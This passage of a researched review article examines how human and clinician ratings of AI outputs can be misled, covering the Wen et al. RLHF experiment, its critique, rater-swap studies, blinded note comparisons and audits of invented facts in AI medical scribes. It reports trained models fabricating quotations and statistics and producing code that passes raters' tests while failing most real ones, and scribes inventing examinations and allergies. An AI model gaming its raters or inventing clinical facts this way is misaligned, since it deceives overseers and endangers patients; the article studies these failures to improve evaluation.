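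The raters didn't have enough time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read that much. In three minutes, a rater could only search for the relevant part. Every rater had the same limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much more time would have helped.

Wen and colleagues trained the model with either a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments about these stories or a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. In a second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers trained the model for that task to pass each problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks raters made in the pilot.

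| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers became barely more correct. With the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of the model's answers after training, which is worse than chance.

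After the model was trained with one reward, the share of its wrong answers about stories that raters rejected fell from 59% to 35%. With the other reward, it fell from 53% to 30%. Raters probably detected fewer wrong answers than they rejected, since a rater who guesses will reject some by luck. The theory predicts this fall in detection, but its 36% break-even point doesn't apply directly because Wen's raters judged one answer at a time.

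Raters did worse after the model was trained, even though they tried just as hard. On the stories, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training and wrote slightly more tests. With the general reward, 76% of raters made more mistakes after training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

The model made up evidence both before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. In one example, about funding for open-access journals, the untrained model argued vaguely for the wrong answer. The trained model presented what looked like quotations from the source, with named researchers, dates and sums of money. Wen and colleagues describe this statistical evidence as fabricated, but the rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer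 is correct."

Training also removed other signs of error that people rely on. The early model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which raters spotted easily, while the trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on running a few tests instead. One of these programs passed every test that a rater wrote for it but only 27% of the full set. The early model's program passed 58% of the full set but usually failed a rater's first test.

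As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### The reward model that never saw the story

The strongest criticism of this experiment is about what the models could see. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were building on Wen's code when they noticed that their trained models answered "A" almost every time, or "B" almost every time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues published already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

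They traced this to missing text. The reward model scored an answer and its argument without the story, so it couldn't be used to check whether the answer was right. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions had become impossible to answer. Training on such questions can teach a model to sound right but not to find the correct answer.

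According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that it had limited the information by design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never explains the limitation. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the main model's inputs, even though that model saw a shortened version. A reader could hardly have spotted the problem from the appendix.

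Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. To find out which change mattered, they cut the stories again but kept the other two changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but, unlike in their rerun of the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and either the newer model or the reasoning step stopped the decline. Their computing budget was too small to test those two separately.

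This weakens Wen's result as evidence about ordinary training. With the source available, the model could raise its reward more easily by answering correctly. The critics accept that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people, but think the experiment greatly exaggerates how much. Their evidence on the programming task is weaker. They found that Wen's set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun the training.

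They also didn't repeat the part with human raters. Wen's raters had the full story and accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, so the criticism doesn't undermine the finding about people. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those errors were.

The flaw may be as informative for AI scribes as the experiment. A developer who trains a reward model on notes without their transcripts recreates the flaw. The model can learn that good notes about a cough usually include a chest examination, but it can't detect when the doctor never did one. Raters who check every statement against the transcript would help less than they should, because the model would be trained on their choices without the evidence behind them.

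### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

A more recent experiment tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people online to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the comparisons, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

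In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer for its "specific and accurate information".

This experiment tested memory and attention more than fact-checking, and real projects don't swap people's choices. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, but it does cast doubt on the common safeguard of asking raters to give a reason. Wenbin Wu found that explanations given after an unnoticed swap were no different in length or timing from genuine ones. A rater who writes that a note is "accurate and complete" may never have compared it with anything. Asking raters for the transcript line that supports the examination finding would be more useful,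 because no such line exists for note B.

In the second part of the study, Wu tested how bad labels affect reward models. He reversed some of the choices in a public set of comparisons at random, then trained models of two sizes on the result. With 10% of choices reversed, accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a pair fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the gap in scores between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% of choices reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

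Wu also found that reversing the choices in the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those in the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. A fluent note with one invented finding and a plainer, faithful note will often have close scores, so rater errors on such pairs may be disproportionately damaging.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training choices were reversed, so that the choices carried no information, the picks were no better than random. Yet the reward model's scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching them would have seen steady progress. The scores also tracked answer length more closely than before. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original choices, which may themselves contain errors, so the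 test measures only the damage from the added errors.

Shared blind spots would be harder to detect than random reversals, because the comparisons that a developer holds back for testing contain the same mistakes as the training data. A reward model that has learned to prefer invented examinations will score well on those comparisons. A developer can detect this preference by planting invented facts in some of the test pairs, as Wu and Aji did, and counting how often the reward model prefers the invented version.

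## Blinded comparisons: what clinicians prefer when they judge notes and answers

Clinicians have two advantages over crowd workers when rating notes. They know which findings and doses are implausible, so they may notice more invented facts, and they know what a false finding can lead to, so they may weigh it more heavily. Both advantages matter in the simple model. Blinded comparisons, in which clinicians don't know who or what wrote each text, give fairly encouraging evidence about how heavily clinicians weigh invented facts, but very little about how well they notice them.

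### Two notes for each of 97 visits

Palm and colleagues, a team led by the AI scribe company Suki, used recordings of 97 outpatient visits in five specialties from Suki's database. Suki's software drafted a note for each visit, and a specialist who hadn't been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from that specialty, who had access to the recording and transcript, then scored both notes and said which they preferred.

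The raters reported invented content in 31% of their reviews of AI notes and 20% of their reviews of physician notes, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Yet they preferred the AI note 89 times (47%) and the physician's note 74 times (39%), and apparently had no preference the other 26 times. The 20% rate for physician notes is higher than one might expect, perhaps partly because the raters flagged some inferences that the writers considered reasonable.

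| Criterion, scored 1 to 5 | Physician notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Comprehensible | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Useful | 4.03 | 4.05 |
| Synthesized | 4.22 | 4.09 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Average of all ten criteria | 4.25 | 4.20 |

The full list also includes fairness and suitability for the specialty, on which the two kinds of note hardly differed. The average score slightly favoured the physicians' notes (p = 0.04), although raters picked the AI notes more often. The average gives every criterion the same weight, but raters choosing a note can use their own weights. They picked the AI notes despite marking them down most for wordiness, so they probably cared more about thoroughness than brevity.

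The yes/no question about invented content didn't distinguish serious inventions from trivial ones, so those in the 31% may be mostly serious or mostly trivial.

### What 89 votes against 74 can support

Of the 163 votes that expressed a preference, 55% went to the AI note. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so the votes don't show that clinicians prefer AI notes even when they can see the invented facts.

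Even this calculation treats the votes as independent, which they weren't. Palm and colleagues give percentages for each rater, from which one can work back to the number of votes in each specialty:

| Specialty | Preferred the physician's note | Preferred the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 8 | 21 |
| Orthopaedics | 8 | 22 |
| Cardiology | 10 | 24 |
| Paediatrics | 22 | 16 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 26 | 6 |

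In each specialty, both raters leaned the same way. But one physician wrote all of a specialty's comparison notes, so the raters may have been judging that person's writing as much as the software's. Without obstetrics and gynaecology, the AI would have led by 83 votes to 48, while a better writer in cardiology might have erased its overall lead. Palm and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The study is closer to a comparison of one program with five physicians, in which raters preferred the program's notes to those of three physicians.

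The blinding may also have been imperfect. Raters saw the notes as "Model 1" and "Model 2", and one of the paper's figures identifies Model 1 as the AI. If the labels stayed the same across the 20 visits, a rater could have learned each author's style and guessed which was the AI.

The biggest gap is that Palm and colleagues don't link the flags to the votes. Raters flagged the AI note in about 60 reviews, and in 100 reviews they either preferred the physician's note or had no preference. All the flags could therefore fall within those 100 reviews, which would mean that raters saw nothing wrong with the AI note in any of the 89 reviews where they preferred it. It is just as possible that they preferred most of the AI notes they flagged. The same people answered both questions about the same notes, so a count from the original data would settle this.

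The study also does not measure q, the detection rate. Nobody checked the notes independently of the raters, so the results omit any inventions that both raters missed.

### High totals for notes with false details

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at an Australian hospital service. Before the trial, they ran an AI scribe silently in five clinics and compared its notes with the doctors' own. One senior clinician on the project team scored 18 pairs against the transcripts, using eight PDQI-9 items. Memon and colleagues do not mention blinding.

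The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.56, but the AI notes scored lower for accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83. Over 18 notes, the AI trailed by three points on accuracy and led by 14 on organization and 11 on thoroughness. Three points from a single rater are weak evidence that the software was less accurate, but the scores show how easily other items can outweigh accuracy in a total.

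The rater also scored the 18 AI notes for freedom from invented content. They averaged 4.83 out of 5, so between one and three of them must have lost marks. This score didn't count towards the total, and the rater didn't score the doctors' notes for invented content.

A randomised trial found a larger gap in quality scores. In *ChatGPT's Ability to Assist with Clinical Documentation*, Baker, Dwyer and colleagues (2024) had 11 medical students and orthopaedic surgeons interview actors playing patients. Each participant wrote three histories of the complaint, one by typing, one by dictation and one with ChatGPT. In the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Bracken, Reilly and colleagues (2025) give the trial's average PDQI-9 scores as 35.9 for ChatGPT, 31.6 for dictation and 30.4 for typing. They put a good note at about 36.6. Four of the 11 ChatGPT histories contained fictitious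 elements.

Inaccuracy can lower a PDQI-9 score by at most four points, and ChatGPT led dictation by 4.3. ChatGPT would therefore still have ranked first even if the accuracy score of every one of its histories had dropped from perfect to the lowest possible.

With only 11 histories, the true rate of false details could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%, and the version of ChatGPT is long out of date. Baker and colleagues also found poor agreement between raters about quality. But the scale's arithmetic doesn't depend on the sample or the model, so it would apply equally to notes from a current scribe.

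### When clinicians prefer the physician's text

Other studies have favored notes written by clinicians. Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and obtained notes from 11 AI scribes and three clinicians. Some recordings had background noise, accented speech or speakers wearing masks, and six blinded raters scored each note, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the AI notes scored lower in every domain, including accuracy. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) names thoroughness, organization and usefulness as particular weaknesses.

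The AI notes in the Suki and Australian studies were stronger on thoroughness and organization. In both studies and in Reddy's, the notes that did better on those two qualities also won the vote or the higher total. This fits the idea that clinicians reward a full, orderly note, but Reddy's raters also found the human notes more accurate, so accuracy could explain their scores instead. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* has the same ambiguity, because physicians' notes scored higher for correctness (4.90 against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06) as well as for readability and completeness.

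Asking raters separately about trust can reveal differences that are hidden in a total score. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a blinded comparison of 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital in 2025. The two kinds of summary had the same median total, 14 out of 15, because the AI summaries were less complete but more concise. Yet both raters trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%, and they rejected nine AI summaries outright.

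### What a blinded clinician can't see

Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, had two physicians rate 475 notes by 20 family doctors. About half of the notes were from before the doctors began using an AI scribe. With the scribe, the average score for quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 5, and for clarity from 4.42 to 4.73. The raters saw only the final note, after the doctor had edited it, and not the patient record or the scribe's output, so a tidy but invented chest examination could have raised those scores.

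The two physicians also disagreed about whether overall quality had improved, as one thought, or declined slightly, as the other did. Nobody can now settle the question from the source, because the software deleted the audio immediately and the transcripts within a day. Deleting them protects patients' privacy, but a clinic that wants to check its notes for invented facts has to get consent to keep some recordings.

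*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, describes an error that a rater found by checking the full record. An AI summary stated that the doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. Few clinicians would question this, since it is the usual reason for an increase. But the record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The repeat blood test that would have shown whether control was worsening hadn't been done yet.

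Even doctors who were in the room can't always tell whether a note is accurate. One doctor in the Australian trial described finding a long, unexpected passage in a draft and wasn't sure whether the conversation it recorded had taken place. The doctor said, "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall the whole consultation," and added that checking could take as long as writing the note.

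### Votes beside the same clinician's safety scores

A much larger dataset, on a different task, has the link missing from the Suki study. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons on a platform called MOOVE. For each comparison, they read two models' answers to a clinical question or case and chose the better one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for content that could mislead or harm.

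These answers to medical questions weren't based on a consultation, so accuracy here means agreement with the facts and current guidelines. The data can show how clinicians weigh the faults they see, but not how well they would check a note against a transcript.

For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had the vote and the same clinician's scores for both answers. They report how often the chosen answer scored worse than the rejected one, and how often it scored no better. Subtracting one figure from the other separates the ties:

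| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the safety criterion, the chosen answer scored no higher than the other, and that in 19.8% it scored no higher on any criterion. But nearly all of those votes involved tied scores, and a clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe can sensibly choose the clearer one. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time.

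Those rates are close to the 95% assumed in the simple model for raters who notice an invention. They suggest that clinicians rarely vote for an answer they know to be less safe, which is an improvement on the crowd workers who rated long, wrong answers above short, correct ones. The paper's title is therefore harsher than this part of its evidence warrants.

Some of the agreement may be artificial. The same clinician gave both the vote and the scores, and one who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their raters. More importantly, an error the clinician missed affects neither. Two answers can tie on harmlessness because both are safe, or because the rater overlooked a dangerous drug interaction in one. These cases look the same in the MOOVE data, so q remains unknown here too.

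### How much of the vote is presentation

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. They score each model with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. The last column below converts this score into the probability that the model typically gave to the clinician's choice.

| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
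|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing to answer or advising escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers divide each of the first three figures by their sum, and so attribute 51.6% of the explained preference to what they call surface features and 48.3% to safety. In urology, the surface share was 66%. They conclude that surface features outweigh safety.

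I don't think the split can bear that much weight.

 

The two groups overlap heavily. The safety scores alone reach 0.551 and the surface features alone reach 0.588, but all the features together reach only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the figure by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The rest is common to both groups, and no calculation of shares can assign it to either. Completeness is also an odd thing to call a surface feature, because leaving the warning signs of a heart attack out of an answer about chest pain makes the answer both incomplete and unsafe.

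Length is the feature most clearly related to presentation, and the chosen answers tended to be longer. Longer answers also failed on harmlessness more often, with 49.7% of ratings at −1 or below, against 22.6% for shorter ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's results by model, where no listed model fails on harmlessness in more than 18.0% of ratings. The two analyses must count failures differently, so the contrast between long and short answers is safer to use than the percentages.

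### Popular models and safe models

The paper's warning has more support when it is applied to leaderboards, which rank models by preference. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, also had the highest failure rate on harmlessness in the table, at 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last, failed in 6.8%.

The overall relationship is less clear. Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures and interpret it as misalignment. That interpretation fits if they measured preference by rank, where 1 is the most popular, because a negative correlation would then mean that popular models fail more often. If they used preference scores, popular models fail less often, which would undercut their argument.

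Neither reading matches their published results. The correlation calculated from their table is about −0.06 with preference scores and +0.11 with ranks, which is effectively no relationship. The table lists only 12 of the study's 13 models, and an extreme result for the missing one might explain some of the difference. The researchers also write that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every harmlessness average is positive, and the only negative accuracy average is for the ninth-ranked model.

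A correlation near zero would still mean that popularity is a poor guide to safety, but the models didn't face the same tasks. Five also interpreted electrocardiograms, and clinicians found a significant failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of those answers. The others answered only text questions, so Elhassan and colleagues caution against comparing the models directly. Comparing votes with scores is more reliable because it uses one clinician's judgement of two answers to the same question.

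*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier paper on the platform by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons. It also involved 736 clinicians and 13 models, so it probably overlaps with the larger dataset and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### Reversing votes that contradict the scores

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's vote when the clinician prefers one answer but gives the other a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. They then refit the Bradley–Terry model. In the resulting safety-adjusted ranking, several of the more cautious models rise and some persuasive but weaker ones fall.

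Given the contradiction rates, the rule can reverse at most about 6% of the scored votes. It is also blunt, since a one-point difference in accuracy reverses a vote even if the chosen answer was less harmful.

In the simple model, raters who notice the invention still prefer the fluent note 5% of the time, and the adjustment would correct those votes. It can't correct the votes of raters who miss the invention, because they have no reason to score that note lower. The faithful note would then win whenever q exceeded 33%, compared with 36% before. If raters who noticed errors chose the faithful note only 60% of the time, the benefit would be much larger, with the break-even point falling from 71% to 33%. Reversing votes therefore helps mainly when raters notice errors but give them too little weight, which the MOOVE clinicians rarely did.

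### Why a fuller note deserves credit

Clinicians who prefer fuller notes often have good reasons. Doctors in the Australian trial said that the scribe's notes were more complete than their own, and one had started sending comprehensive summaries to Australia's disability insurance scheme, having previously had time only for minimal letters. In an evaluation of outpatient letters that Bracken and colleagues report, 70% of those written with an AI scribe scored above 25 out of 30, compared with 29% of those written without it. The evaluation identified no invented content.

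Omissions can harm patients too, and they may be far more common than inventions. Bracken and colleagues describe a test in which notes by ChatGPT-4 averaged 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions and 10.5% additions. A rating scheme that penalised only additions would favour the shortest note, however much it left out. In the Suki study, thoroughness was the physicians' lowest score.

However, orthopaedic clinicians in the Australian trial tended to want brief notes, and some clinicians found that repeating material from earlier notes made the record less clear. The right length depends on who will read the note and what they need to do next.

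In the cough case, a clinician could reasonably prefer note B to note A, because a colleague taking the next call would want B's fuller history and follow-up advice. But with a single vote between the two notes, the clinician can't reward those details without also rewarding B's invented chest examination.

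## Audits of AI scribes: how often notes contain invented facts, and how the reviewing rule changes the count

Auditors check a note line by line against the recording or transcript, so they can catch an invented chest examination even in a note that every rater preferred. But they must decide what counts as an error, and in a recent audit of three commercial scribes, that decision changed the count more than eightfold.

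### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial AI scribes. The set consisted of 57 recordings of UK clinicians talking to actors, 45 simulated visits to US clinics and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565.

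The paper is a preprint, and its lead author works at Composo, which builds evaluation tools. A high error rate helps to sell such tools. However, the team used none of Composo's commercial products in the audit and published its prompts, the models' verdicts and every finding. It withheld the notes because the vendors' terms restrict republication.

The audit had two stages. In the first, which aimed to miss as few errors as possible, a language model, Claude Opus 5, checked every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.

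The second stage was designed to remove doubtful candidates. Two models from different companies read the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute each candidate if they could defensibly do so. A candidate counted if both models upheld it, and a third model decided if they disagreed. This left 618 candidates, about one in ten. The model fees for both stages were about $530.

At least one surviving error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This count includes notes with omissions or mis-recorded facts as well as those with invented facts. Additions made up 29% of the findings, wrong details 33% and omissions 23%. The 31% figure for Suki's AI notes is the share of reviews that reported invented content, so the close match is a coincidence.

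The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for ten scenarios that one author wrote without knowing what errors the others had set out to provoke. The 31.3% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for any one clinic's notes. The audit also doesn't show whether scribes do worse than doctors, because no doctor wrote notes of the same consultations.

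### Invented examinations, allergies and names

Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. This commercial scribe made the same kind of error as note B, which also contains an invented finding. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations. They can't say how often the scribes documented telephone calls correctly, because their data don't reliably label which consultations were remote.

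The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medication. One note replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. A third halved the dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

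In the aspirin case, as with the muffled dose discussed earlier, the scribe filled the gap when it could have written that the answer was inaudible. The scribes did the same with names and sex. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

Some errors don't fit easily into either invention or omission. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, and two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. In another, the clinician still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG), but the note recorded it as done. A rater who searches the transcript for "ECG" will find the term and may well accept the statement.

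Several passes often caught the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The 42 findings of invented examinations on remote consultations represent about 13 distinct errors.

### The 24.8% figure

The scribes received only the consultation, with no patient record. In a clinic, the software often has the patient's name, sex and appointment date, so some of the inventions might not have happened there. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the share of notes with an error, leaving out invented identities and vague times that a scribe had turned into calendar dates. The share fell to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%).

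These two groups made up 22% of the findings, but removing them cleared only 37 of the 177 affected notes, because the other 140 had other errors too. Fox and colleagues warn that 24.8% isn't the rate for a scribe connected to the patient record. That connection might also prevent other errors, such as wrong drug names, and it might not prevent every wrong identity.

### What the clinicians' checks establish

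Language models both found and checked the errors, so the result depends on whether the surviving errors are real. A physician, who is also an author, reviewed 21 of them without knowing that the models had upheld them, and judged 20 to be real. An outside clinician reviewed 12 others and judged all of them to be real. Both clinicians had the full note, the full transcript and the evidence for each alleged error.

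The packs also contained 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected at the hostile stage. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors too, and graded 11 of them critical. In one, the note recorded a clinician's advice about meningitis rashes as a rash seen on the patient.

Between them, the two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 alleged errors, but a clinician who tends to agree with any plausible allegation would have produced the same results. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this. Neither pack included deliberately false allegations, and adding a few to each would have tested for this tendency.

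The physician author reviewed ten refused omissions and called none of them a real omission, abstaining on two. But eight of the ten items showed only part of the note, so this check couldn't establish whether the missing fact appeared elsewhere in it.

None of these checks measures q, the detection rate, because the clinicians didn't have to find the errors themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint that comes closer, by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the vendor they evaluated. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes. It probably wasn't always right, so the true figure could be higher.

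### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors, again under a different instruction. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

The model's original instruction ("refute" in the table) was to be "a hard skeptic" and to refute any candidate that was clinically immaterial or was a paraphrase, a documentation convention or a justified inference. It included the line "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." The new instruction ("sign-off") was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

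| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | Refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction changed the share of upheld candidates by 70 percentage points, while adding a second company's model and a tie-break changed it by only one. Every candidate that the full panel upheld also passed under the sign-off instruction, so both rules count the clearest errors but differ in how many less clear ones they include.

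Under the same instruction, GPT-5.5 on its own flagged twice as many notes as Claude did. The headline figure of one note in three therefore also depends heavily on which model was the stricter reviewer.

For someone writing a rubric, the main weakness of the experiment is that the two instructions differ in at least three ways. They set different thresholds for importance, treat documentation habits differently, and resolve doubtful cases in opposite directions. The experiment doesn't show which change accounted for most of the difference in results. Testing the changes one at a time would be much more useful to rubric writers, and the team has published the prompts needed to do it.

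The instruction also changed how the products compared. Under the refute instruction, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best, compared with about 1.2 times under the sign-off instruction. The two worse scribes also swapped ranks. If a developer turned the verdicts into preference comparisons, the winner from the same pair of notes would sometimes depend on which instruction the reviewers had followed.

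NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate, as Fox and colleagues point out.

### When reviewers accept clinical inference

A second experiment changed a different part of the rule. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model check notes generated from 100 consultations. They work in the research group at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. The first version of the checker marked a claim as invented unless someone had stated it directly in the conversation. The second also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any "medically reasonable inference".

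The average rate of invented content fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human reviewers put it at 10.4%.

Many of the first checker's rejections were wrong. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "postprandial pain" because the patient had said that it hurt after eating. It would presumably also reject "productive cough" in note B. A scribe trained on those verdicts would learn to copy patients' words instead of writing a usable note.

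The diagnoses are harder to judge. In the printed example, the doctor stops the patient's ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect his stomach and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The note lists two, peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. The second checker accepts both as inferences a trained clinician would make. That's sensible if the note presents them as possibilities, but it lists peptic ulcer disease without qualification, before any test result, so a colleague could mistake a suspected diagnosis for a confirmed one.

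The same note says that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress". The second checker accepts such phrases if the vital signs are normal, but the transcript contains none. This is a milder case than "chest clear on auscultation". The phrase is probably true of a man who walked in and chatted, and the doctor may well have seen this, but the transcript doesn't record it.

The note also describes the man as 54 years old with a "15 pack-year" smoking history. The transcript doesn't give his age. He says he smoked for about fifteen years but never says how much, and a pack-year means a pack a day for a year.

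Vachhani and colleagues' second checker must still reject a drug, a dose or a test with no basis in the conversation, so an invented chest examination should fail. But their evidence that it catches such errors is weak. The paper shows both checkers rejecting two fabrications, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, yet neither appears in the note it prints.

Unlike the first checker, the second also had a medical knowledge base and could look for support anywhere in the source, so the new definition of an inference may not explain the whole drop. Similar averages also don't establish that the checker agreed with the human reviewers, since each could flag about 10% of claims but flag entirely different ones.

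### Weighing strict against lenient review

These two papers use "strict" in opposite senses. Fox and colleagues call the refute instruction strict because it makes an accusation against a note harder to uphold, which favors the note. Vachhani and colleagues object to a checker that judges the note itself too harshly.

A reviewer who demands strong evidence of an error raises few false alarms and produces a list that most clinicians would accept, but also rejects some real errors, more often for some types than others. Under the refute instruction, the models upheld 32% of alleged dose errors and 25% of alleged fabrications, both of which a reader can check against the text. They upheld only 8% of candidates from the search for unperformed examinations and 4.5% from the search for plans written up as done. Some of the rejected candidates were surely false alarms, but the outside clinician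 overturned one rejection that involved skin findings written up as if the skin had been examined. Because the rule allows "documentation convention" as a reason to dismiss a candidate, it seems likely to exclude some of the inventions that matter most in a telephone note.

A strict reviewer catches these errors but buries them among lesser complaints. Under the sign-off instruction, the reviewer upheld 88.5% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% under the refute instruction. The reviewer also found nearly nine errors per note under the sign-off instruction, and at least one error in 96.5% of notes. If raters could only pass or fail a note by that standard, almost every pair would tie because both notes would fail, and the model would learn very little from the ratings.

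Clinicians can't simply settle the standard by consensus either. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

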